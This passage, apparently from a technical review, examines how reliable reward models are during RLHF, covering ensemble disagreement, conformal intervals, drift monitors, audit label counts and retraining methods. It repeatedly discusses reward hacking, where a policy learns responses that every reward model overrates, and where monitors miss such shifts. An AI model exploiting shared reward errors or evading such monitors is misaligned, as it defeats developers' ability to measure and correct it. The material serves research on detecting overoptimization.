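In the table, the ensemble whose members disagree most has the most accurate mean, and the one whose members disagree least has the least accurate mean. Agreement between members is therefore a poor basis for choosing between ensembles. When the correlation between members' errors is 0.8, averaging infinitely many members would still leave a typical error of 0.89.

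The correlation can also change as the policy changes. If the policy learns to produce a feature that every member overrates, c grows while the private errors stay the same, so s doesn't rise. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores alone can recover c. Suppose five members all score a long response 3. Its true quality could be 3 with no shared error, or 1 with a shared error of 2. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information, such as a human label or an exact check of the answer.

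A stronger reward model is a poor substitute for that information. If its errors are independent of the members' errors and have a variance of 0.3, subtracting its scores inflates the estimated variance of the shared error by 0.3. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors, because then only the true shared error appears in both comparisons. They recommend measures that work differently, such as an answer key and a held-out judge. If an outside model shares the members' biases, subtracting its scores cancels part of the shared error and makes it look smaller than it is.

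They also calculate how much selection can exploit what averaging leaves behind. If the mean's error has variance v and no heavy tail, the selected response out of K is overrated on average by at most

√( 2 v log K )

plus any offset for the prompt. For the best of 64 responses, this limit is 2.88 with a single model, 2.64 with five members at a correlation of 0.8, and 1.29 with five independent members. The limit also applies when later candidates depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors keep an average of zero and the same bound on their spread throughout the search. A policy that has learned to write responses the whole ensemble overrates breaks that condition.

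Direct evidence that disagreement tracks error is weak. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found only a weak relation between an ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all members shared the same pretrained model, and the later results with pretraining seeds fit that explanation.

### Disagreement among people

Reward models can also be uncertain because people disagree. If half of all people prefer a brief answer and half prefer a detailed one, more labels will only confirm the even split. More labels of the right kind would, however, reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data.

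A reward model's Bradley–Terry probability doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose the five members of an ensemble each give a probability of 0.5 that people will prefer response A to response B. They agree that the pair is a toss-up. On another pair, their probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is again 0.5, but now the members disagree about what people want. The variance of a single label splits into two parts:

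p̄ (1 − p̄) = average of p_j (1 − p_j) + variance of p_j

Both pairs have a total of 0.25. In the first, all of it is expected disagreement among people. In the second, about 0.12 is expected disagreement among people and 0.13 is disagreement among the reward models. The second pair is the better candidate for a new label, so this breakdown is useful to a developer who picks responses for labelling or adversarial training. A shared error makes this calculation misleading too, because five reward models that all give 0.5 may have made the same mistake.

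Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, address the related problem that some labellers are more consistent than others. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number that depends on the labeller's background, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. A larger number means the labeller chooses the higher-reward response more reliably. This accounts for inconsistent labelling but assumes a single true reward. The model can represent two groups with opposite tastes only by giving one group a negative multiplier, which under this model means irrational or adversarial labelling.

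### A confidence interval from one reward model

Liu and colleagues also obtain uncertainty estimates without an ensemble. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, r = θᵀφ, and estimate the weights θ from the comparisons. Standard statistical theory then gives a 95% confidence interval for the reward of any response:

r ± 1.96 √( φᵀ S φ / n )

Here n is the number of comparisons, and S/n is the estimated covariance matrix of the weights. The interval is wide for responses with features that varied little in the training pairs, so it has the same form as the distance penalty that Miao and colleagues derived.

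They applied this to 42,306 preference pairs from 1,500 people, using 2,048 features from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. In one example, two language models each reviewed a science fiction film. The reviews received rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the rewards didn't show which review was better. A person could have helped by noticing that the second review named James Cameron as the film's producer and then said Will Smith played him.

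Liu and colleagues also used the lower end of the interval to choose among up to 128 responses to each of 805 prompts. Measured by a gold reward model, this improved ordinary best-of-N selection by 0.7% to 2.2% at all five values of N. Across four versions of best-of-N, using the lower end won 17 of 20 comparisons.

They used only simulations, where they knew the true reward, to check how often the intervals contained it. The rate was between 91.7% and 95.3%, close to the intended 95%. But in these simulations, the true reward really was a weighted sum of the features the method used.

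That assumption determines whether the intervals remain valid after a shift. In the toy case, one of the straight lines gives a 95% interval of about 3.04 ± 0.24 at x = 2, where the true reward is 0. Adding an x² term makes the assumption true. The interval at x = 2 then has a half-width of about 3.1, which is too wide to be useful for predicting the reward but correctly shows how little information the ratings provide there.

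### Does conformal coverage survive a shift?

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the form of the reward. A developer sets aside some examples with known ratings, called the calibration set, and measures the reward model's error on each. The developer then gives each new example an interval wide enough to have covered most of the calibration ratings. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest error sets the width. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration set, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval covers its rating at least 90% of the time.

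Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model on this principle. It predicts several quantiles of the rating a response might receive, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings would fall below. The median serves as the reward. The interval consists of neighbouring bands between quantiles, and the calibration set determines how many bands it includes. A response with widely spread quantiles gets a wide interval, and the method reduces its influence on policy training by the factor

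signal variance / ( signal variance + noise variance )

The noise variance comes from the width of the interval. If the signal variance is 4 and the noise variance is 12, the response counts only a quarter as much.

The tests ranked responses by estimated uncertainty and measured how well the reward model predicted the ratings of the half with lower uncertainty. The table gives R², the share of variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

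| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Conformal reward model | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The conformal model clearly beat the ensemble, but the comparison used ordinary test data from the same datasets. Pan and colleagues describe the method as a way to reduce reward hacking, yet their main experiments involve no policy training. They acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy training may make the intervals less reliable.

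The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that changing their order wouldn't change the probability of seeing them. Policy training breaks this requirement. In the toy case, suppose a developer calibrates a 90% interval for the straight line on noisy ratings between x = 0 and x = 0.5, which gives a half-width of about 0.17. The interval covers 88% of ratings at x = 0.5, only 27% at x = 0.75, and almost none at x = 1, where the best response is. Coverage therefore fails well before the true reward starts to fall.

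Selecting high-scoring responses can break the guarantee even if the policy doesn't change. Suppose true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. An interval of ±1.64 around the score contains the true reward for 90% of random responses, but for only about half of those selected by best-of-64 sampling, because the selected responses tend to have large positive errors.

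A network that predicts quantiles learns to give wider intervals where ratings of similar responses vary, mostly because raters are inconsistent or quality is hard to predict. It might also give wider intervals to unfamiliar responses, but its training provides no reason to expect this. The network may represent an unfamiliar response much like familiar ones with consistently high ratings, and then the interval will be narrow.

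Pan and colleagues included two versions of conformal prediction designed for changing data in their comparison, but again tested them without a shift. One gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, which works only if the calibration set contains such examples. The other widens or narrows its intervals according to how often recent intervals contained the true rating, so it needs true ratings of recent responses, which people have to provide when a policy writes something new.

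### When distance and disagreement point in opposite directions

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which distance from the training data and disagreement between reward models did not rise together, though both are supposed to reveal unfamiliar responses. The team used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They then trained each version further on school-level maths problems against three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models.

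| Strength of the DPO penalty | Distance from the training data | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | between the other two | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

The more cautious policies produced responses closer to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed more about them. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that these policies concentrate on a narrow set of responses that happen to be hard for the reward models to score.

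The evidence for a general pattern is weak. With three settings and one family of models, the rank correlations of +1 and −1 mean very little, because three points fall into perfect order, rising or falling, by chance one time in three. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for the link between the penalty and reward hacking, but an exact test on three points can't produce a value that low. Its measure of hacking is also hard to interpret, since the gap between the normalised proxy reward and true accuracy was mostly negative. The proposed mechanism has problems too. The policies had nearly the same entropy, a measure of how varied their word choices are, and the proof in the appendix implies that a stronger penalty should raise entropy, not lower it.

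The two measurements may not describe the same responses, because the team measured distance before the further training but computed the ensemble's spread during it. They also used cosine distance from the average training example, which Miao and colleagues found nearly useless for separating bad responses from normal ones. Finally, they did not correct for the reward models' free offsets, which could account for part of the standard deviation.

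Still, disagreement may not increase with distance from the training data. Reward models trained on different samples of that data may disagree about a familiar kind of response if its labels conflict. Far from the data, they may agree because they extrapolate in the same way, as the five straight lines nearly do at x = 2.

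## How can individual scores be turned into a reliable alarm?

Detectors such as the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and ensemble disagreement produce one number per input. A developer can use these numbers to flag single inputs, or pool them to judge whether a whole batch has moved away from familiar data. Pooling works much better than flagging single inputs when the detector is weak.

### Why single flags mislead

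*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score. By that paper's convention, the detector that LeVine and colleagues tested missed 71.5% of the pairs with translated summaries while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar pairs.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs are unfamiliar. The detector flags about 143 of them, along with 475 of the 9,500 familiar pairs, so only 23% of its flags are correct. It misses the other 357 unfamiliar pairs. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common unfamiliar pairs are. It would be 85% if half of all pairs were unfamiliar, and 3% if one in 200 were.

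The total number of flags is more informative. If nothing had changed, the detector would flag about 500 of the 10,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 22. The actual total of about 618 is more than five standard deviations higher, so the developer can be confident that something has changed without knowing which pairs are responsible. With only 1,000 pairs, the expected number of flags rises from 50 to 62, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the change only about half the time.

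### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs a reference set, a recent window of inputs, a statistic that compares them, a threshold and an action. In the example, the reference set is the familiar pairs used to set the 5% flagging rate. The window is the latest 10,000 pairs, and the statistic is the number of flags. The threshold could be 536 flags, which the count would exceed by chance alone about 5% of the time. The action could be to have people label a random sample of the window.

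The choice of reference set determines what an alarm means. To monitor a policy during training, a developer can give the SFT model and the current policy the same prompts, so that only the responses differ. To watch for new kinds of prompts, the developer can keep the policy fixed. If both the policy and the prompts change, the developer can't tell which one caused an alarm, and the free offset between prompts can shift the rewards even when response quality stays the same.

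The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability of Miao and colleagues fits this scheme. The reference set is the SFT model's responses, and the statistic is the share of outliers. If the p-values were exact, 1,000 responses from an unchanged policy would contain 16 or more outliers slightly less than 5% of the time, so 16 would be a reasonable threshold for a single check.

### Comparing two batches

Counting flags discards information, because it treats a score just past the cut-off like an extreme one. Two-sample tests compare all the values to check whether both batches could have come from the same distribution.

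The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test can turn scores into an alarm when each response has a single score. For every value z, it compares the share of reference scores below z with the share of recent scores below z, and its statistic is the largest difference. If 60% of reference scores but only 48% of recent scores are below 1.0, the statistic is at least 0.12. With 1,000 independent scores in each batch, chance produces a statistic above about 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the test would raise an alarm.

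Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares lists of numbers, such as a reward model's internal representations. It uses a similarity function k that is close to 1 for nearby representations and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

If the batches come from the same distribution, an old response is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is near zero. To get a p-value, the developer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large as the original. Responses to the same prompt should stay together in the shuffle, since they aren't independent.

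*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes another way to compare batches, using a classifier. The developer labels old examples 0 and new ones 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a test set, for instance of equal size. The developer then trains a classifier to tell old from new and measures its accuracy on the test set. If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be near 50%. With 1,000 test examples, accuracy above about 52.6% would be significant at the 5% level.

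*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on images with simulated shifts, such as added noise, rotation and missing classes. The table shows the share of shifts each method detected, by number of new images. The KS tests used the output probabilities of an ordinary image classifier, with one test per class and a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. MMD used features from an untrained network.

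| Method | 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on output probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on network features | 27% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The old-versus-new classifier needed the most data. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, also found in simulations that tests based on classification accuracy detected fewer differences than multivariate statistical tests. They examined several possible causes, including that accuracy is a coarse measure and that it uses the data inefficiently. However, the classifier can rank the new examples by how confidently it classifies them as new. A developer who reads the top of that list may see at once that the policy has started apologising or that a customer has begun sending legal contracts.

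Shifts that affected few images were hard to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10% of the images, even the KS tests detected just 25% of shifts with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. Encouragingly, the model's own outputs worked best, but their image classifier produced ten probabilities, while a scalar reward model produces only one number. A KS test on the rewards will miss any change in the responses that doesn't alter the distribution of rewards.

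### Checking every day

A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. If nothing changes, a developer who runs it on a new batch every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Rechecking a sample as it grows also makes a false alarm more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this on simulated data with a conventional confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. Its failure rate stayed within 10% when they checked once but soon exceeded 10% when they rechecked as data arrived.

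Stricter thresholds can limit false alarms from repeated looks, but they make real shifts harder to detect. To keep the total false alarm rate at or below 5% over unlimited looks, a developer could set the rate for the i-th look to 0.3/(π²i²). This is about 3% for the first look and 0.003% for the thirtieth.

Sequential tests avoid much of this loss by accumulating evidence across looks. In one kind, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each batch that the distribution has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it hasn't. If the distribution never changes, the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so a developer who raises the alarm at that point has a lifetime false alarm rate of at most 5%. If a real shift lets the wealth grow by 10% per batch, the alarm comes after 32 batches.

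*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to scores of a language model's behaviour, with a tolerance for small changes. The test accepts any function that scores a prompt and response, so a reward model could supply the scores. It would then detect changes in the rewards, which don't necessarily mean that the reward model has become less accurate.

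### Shift without harm, and harm without shift

Large batches make even trivial changes statistically significant. With 10,000 scores in each batch, the KS threshold falls to about 0.019. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a change in the mean of only 0.05 standard deviations produces a difference that large.

Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The p-value for the difference was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but when they checked for harm, they found none. In another test, they trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on views from the other. The monitor correctly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. Moving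 Stiennon and colleagues' reward model from Reddit posts to news articles would probably have set off the same kind of alarm.

Looking at the inputs doesn't reliably show whether a shift is harmful either. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on images distorted in several ways. Moving the digit within the image looked the least serious to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of 10 percentage points.

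None of these tests can detect concept shift, because it does harm without changing the inputs. A developer could check for it directly by having current labellers rejudge a random sample of the original pairs. If the reward model agrees with the new labels less often than with the old ones, and labelling is no noisier than before, the standard of judgement has probably changed.

Detecting harm therefore requires some human judgements of current responses. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old data from new, labelling the examples it most confidently classifies as new, and checking the original model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless shifts with few labels. But accuracy on these most unusual examples may be much lower than on the batch as a whole.

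### How many labels does an audit need?

An audit sample is a random set of current responses that people label to measure the reward model's present accuracy. Suppose accuracy was 72% when the developer trained the reward model, and a fall to 66% would be serious. This is close to the loss that LeVine and colleagues measured with translated summaries. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual approximation is

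n = ( 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.72 and p₁ = 0.66, n is about 360 pairs. The developer would raise the alarm if the reward model agreed with people on fewer than about 68% of them. Smaller losses require far more labels:

| Accuracy falls from 72% to | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 62% | about 130 |
| 66% | about 360 |
| 69% | about 1,400 |
| 70% | about 3,200 |

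Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. The 2-point loss with translated posts would take about 3,200 pairs to detect, so a modest audit can rule out a large failure but not a small one.

The formula treats the old accuracy as exactly known. If the developer has to estimate it from a sample of equal size, detecting the fall to 66% takes about 730 pairs from each period. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, so 360 pairs from 60 prompts provide less information than 360 pairs from 360 prompts.

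The audit pairs should also be of the same kind as the pairs used to set the baseline, or accuracy may fall because the new pairs are harder. Having two people label some of the pairs helps check for this. If people agree with each other as often as before but the reward model matches their labels less often, harder pairs are less likely to be the cause of the drop.

Repeated audits raise the same problem as repeated input tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test for labelled data, which a developer can apply to a reward model by counting an error whenever it ranks a pair differently from the labeller. The test computes an upper bound on the old error rate and a lower bound on the current one. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check it after every label. The alarm goes off when

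lower bound on current error > upper bound on old error + tolerance

If the upper bound is 31% and the tolerance is 3 points, the developer gets an alarm only once the data show that the current error exceeds 34%. A smaller loss of accuracy counts as benign, no matter how much the inputs have changed.

When the data keep changing, the "current error" in this test is an average over all labels since monitoring began, which delays the alarm. Suppose the error is 28% for the first 1,000 labels and 34% afterwards. The average takes another 1,000 labels to reach 31%. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, but the chance of ever having one is no longer limited to δ.

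### Combining human and model labels

A language-model judge can label thousands of current pairs cheaply, but its verdicts may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to measure the bias and subtract it. Let D be the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with a labeller. The estimated error rate is

η · D_judge(pairs without human labels) + D_human(audit pairs) − η · D_judge(audit pairs)

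where η sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose η = 1 and the reward model disagrees with the judge on 25% of 2,000 pairs without human labels. On 100 audit pairs, it disagrees with the judge on 27% and with people on 35%. The judge therefore understates the error by 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 25 + 8, or 33%.

This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the audit pairs are a random sample of the same data. The judge's quality only affects how many human labels it saves. If ρ is the correlation between the errors counted from the judge's labels and those counted from human labels, the best η with unlimited judge labels multiplies the number of human labels needed by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 360 pairs to 270, and a correlation of 0.7 to about 180. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the reward model would save few labels,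 because it would rarely count those mistakes as errors.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this estimate in the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. They choose η using only earlier data, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In one experiment, they monitored a 2-billion-parameter model answering benchmark questions, with one true label and 15 model-labelled examples at each step. The questions became harder after step 200, and the average error crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor that used both kinds of label raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels.

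The saving is modest, and both monitors were slow even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came earlier with a better judge, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The true labels were answers to benchmark questions. Savings might be smaller with human preferences, which are noisier and harder for a judge to predict.

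Some methods don't need true labels during monitoring. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks signs of increasing error in production data. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods' guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check, and the label-free monitor in one of their image experiments never raised an alarm. For a reward model, such a method would have to predict errors on unfamiliar responses, and those predictions could fail for the same reason the reward model does.

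### Three gauges during policy training

Developers who train a policy often already have the data to track simpler measures, such as the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, the distribution of rewards, and the gap between the rewards and how often people prefer the policy's responses.

KL divergence can be computed at every training step without labels. Ackermann and colleagues note that it normally grows during training, so an increase alone is no reason to stop. A KL limit from one run could be a useful warning in a similar run with the same reward model, but it could miss changes in prompts or human standards, because these don't necessarily change the KL divergence.

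The reward distribution is just as easy to track, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends doing so. But rewards are supposed to rise during policy training, so a KS test would raise an alarm in a successful run as readily as in a failing one. A shift is easier to interpret once the policy is deployed and no longer changes, because it usually means that the prompts have changed. The survey also recommends looking for more specific signals, such as disagreement among graders and responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from an independent check.

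The gap between reward and human preference is the only one of these metrics that measures harm. Rewards and win rates have different units, so the developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compare them. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the reward of an SFT response from the reward of a policy response, which cancels any constant added to all rewards for that prompt. The formula then converts the difference into a predicted probability that people will prefer the policy's response. If these probabilities average 88% but people prefer the policy's responses only 65% of the time, the gap is 23 percentage points.

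Some gap is normal, since selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. A gap that widens while the human win rate falls is much stronger evidence of overoptimization. But win rates are noisy, and with 400 comparisons at each of two checkpoints, a fall from 60% must be about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of people to follow win rates through training. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a tie counted as half a win. Using GPT-4 makes frequent checks affordable, but people still need to label some of the same comparisons to show whether its errors change as the policy does.

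| Gauge | New human labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the SFT model | None | Rises in good and bad runs |
| Reward distribution | None | Policy training raises rewards by design |
| Predicted minus human win rate | A few hundred per check | Slow, and too noisy for small changes |

A sensible arrangement is to run the label-free tests on every batch and audit early when one raises an alarm. A false alarm leads to at most one unnecessary audit, so the threshold can be fairly loose. The threshold for stopping training or replacing the reward model should be stricter and should depend on human labels. Audits also need a fixed schedule, because the label-free tests may never detect a change in what people want.

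## What can be repaired without new human labels?

If an audit shows that a reward model has become less accurate on current responses, the direct remedy is to have people label some of them. Researchers have also proposed several ways to retrain the reward model without new labels, using only the old preference pairs and new responses, which the policy can generate in any quantity. These methods assume that people would still judge every old pair as they did before, so they address covariate shift but not concept shift.

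### Giving some old pairs more weight

Some old pairs resemble the current policy's responses more than others do. Importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift, makes those pairs count for more. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by

w = π(a | x) π(b | x) / ( π_SFT(a | x) π_SFT(b | x) )

where a and b are the two responses, π is the current policy and π_SFT is the SFT model that wrote them. If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write a and twice as likely to write b, the pair has a weight of 6. If both responses have become half as likely, the weight is 0.25. The probability that people prefer a to b would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels as long as human judgement hasn't changed.

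With unlimited pairs, the weighted loss equals the loss on the current policy's own pairs, which removes the inconsistency that comes from training only on SFT responses. With limited pairs, a few very large weights can dominate training. Suppose responses differ in one normally distributed property and policy training shifts its average. If the KL divergence from the SFT model is D, then N weighted pairs carry about as much information as N · exp(−4D) equally weighted ones. In this simple case, the 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues had would be equivalent to about 5,100 equally weighted pairs at 1 nat, 93 at 2 nats and fewer than 2 at 3 nats. The policies in the experiments moved tens of nats.

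The team therefore flattened the weights by raising each one to the power 0.001. In each round, the team ran PPO for 100,000 samples, computed the weights for the resulting policy, retrained the reward model on the weighted old pairs, and resumed PPO. Each time they switched reward models, they reset the optimizer and PPO's value network, which predicts the reward a response will earn. They also began measuring the KL penalty from the policy at that point instead of the SFT model, because they expected the new reward model to be accurate near that policy.

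The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response. A gold reward model supplied the training labels and judged the results.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
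| Pythia 1B, short instructions | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short instructions | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three random seeds, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 2.9 points, and the other rows are single runs. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard PPO. The method also needs the SFT model's probability for every old response, so it doesn't suit preference data from many unknown sources.

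### Does the weighting do the work?

The gains are large, but they may not come from the weights. Raising a ratio to the power 0.001 flattens even e^100 to about 1.11. In the simple case above, at a KL divergence of 50 nats, the flattened weights would typically differ from one another by about 1.4%. The main experiments also used a mixture of 90% SFT model and 10% current policy as the denominator, which limits any ratio to 10 and any flattened weight to about 1.002. A reward model retrained with such weights learns from almost the same data as before.

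Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using one seed of Pythia 1B:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference, which leaves the reward model unchanged, accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. Three rounds gained another 3.1 points, but this gain may not come from the weighting, because retraining might help even with equal weights. Each training run may give a reward model some errors of its own, as happens with the members of an ensemble, so after retraining the policy would no longer profit from the errors it had learned to exploit.

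Retraining with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run. Its two-round win rates were 74.3% at a power of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. A power of 0.03 reduces a ratio of e^100 to about 20, so the weights still differ substantially, yet the policy was no better.

The evidence for relaxing the KL penalty is stronger than the evidence for the weights. Weakening the penalty alone also improved PPO, though less than the full method did. But if a developer keeps moving the reference policy, nothing makes the trained policy stay close to the data people labelled.

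### Keeping only the closest pairs

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, instead discarded most of the old pairs. They had the current policy answer the prompts from about 75,000 pairs, then used an embedding network, which turns text into a list of numbers, to compare the style of each answer with that of the two old responses. They kept up to 2,000 of the closest pairs, trained the reward model on them, ran PPO, and repeated the process once. The policy was GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019.

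Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 comparisons for each of the four selection rules tested. The opponents were policies trained with PPO using reward models trained on either 2,000 random pairs or 75,000 pairs.

| Kept pairs resemble the current answer in | Against 2,000 random pairs, round 1 → 2 | Against 75,000 pairs, round 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses | 54% → 55% | 38% → 41% |
| Either response | 50% → 53% | 36% → 55% |
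| The rejected response | 53% → 57% | 37% → 55% |
| The preferred response | 56% → 59% | 40% → 41% |

The fairest comparison is the first round against 2,000 random pairs, because at that point both reward models had learned from the same amount of data. Three of the selection rules helped a little and the fourth did not help. All four lost clearly to the full dataset in the first round. The second round is harder to interpret because the rule that did best against the weaker opponent won only 41% of the time against the stronger one, while two others rose by 18 or 19 points.

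A human judgement of an old answer also may not apply to a current answer with a similar style, because the old answer may have none of the current one's mistakes.

### Learning from current responses without labels

*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds the current policy's responses to the reward model's training. The researchers had noticed that as a policy trains, the reward model's scores for its responses to the same prompt become more similar. They took this to mean that the reward model could no longer tell the responses apart, although the responses may also have become more alike.

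The method averages σ(|r₁ − r₂|) over pairs of current responses to a prompt, where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Equal scores contribute 0.5, and scores 2 points apart contribute 0.88. Each training step first changes the reward model's parameters temporarily to spread these scores further apart. It then computes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the old preference pairs using the changed parameters, and applies the resulting gradient to the original parameters. The reward model should therefore learn to fit the old preferences in a way that also lets it separate the new responses.

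But the spread of the scores doesn't depend on which response is better. In the toy case, the straight line gives clearly different scores to responses between x = 1 and x = 2, but ranks them in the wrong order.

Dou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for several rounds, retraining the reward model before each round. For 100 prompts, people compared the trained model's responses with the SFT model's. Each cell shows the percentages of comparisons the trained model won and lost, and the rest were ties.

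| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 – 20 | 44 – 17 | 54 – 30 |
| 2 | 63 – 9 | 65 – 8 | 57 – 31 |
| 3 | 72 – 6 | 69 – 2 | 63 – 22 |
| 4 | 68 – 5 | 65 – 12 | 77 – 16 |
| 5 | not run | not run | 69 – 19 |

The best round also beat ordinary PPO, by 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. However, the team chose that round using the evaluation results, and the policy had been through three or four rounds of training. Several rounds of PPO without the temporary change would have been a fairer baseline, especially since moving the KL reference alone helped so much in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

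On the dialogue data, the reward kept rising in the fourth round while the win rate fell 4 points. On 100 prompts, a fall of that size could be chance, but Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still need people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop.

### Making old and new text look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method for adapting a reward model to a new kind of text, such as another language, using examples of that text but no preferences. DIAL adds a second output to the reward model, called a critic, which learns to distinguish the old text from the new. The rest of the network learns internal representations that the critic can't distinguish, while continuing to fit the old preferences. If this works, the layer that scores English responses should also work on Korean ones.

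The idea comes with a bound:

error on new text ≤ error on old text + ½ K W

K limits how quickly the reward can change as the input changes. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old examples would have to move to become the new ones. The bound assumes that the same true reward applies to both kinds of text.

DIAL was tested on Gemma-2b under four distribution shifts. The table shows accuracy, except in the last row, which shows the rank correlation with human essay grades.

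| Shift | Old labels only | DIAL | Labels for the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal text to ordinary internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

On translated text, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labels in the new languages. On essays, it closed only about 14% of the gap, and two simpler methods did slightly better. Translation changes an answer's wording but mostly preserves what makes it good. A long essay has qualities that a short fragment can't show, such as how its parts fit together, and the old labels presumably contained little about them.

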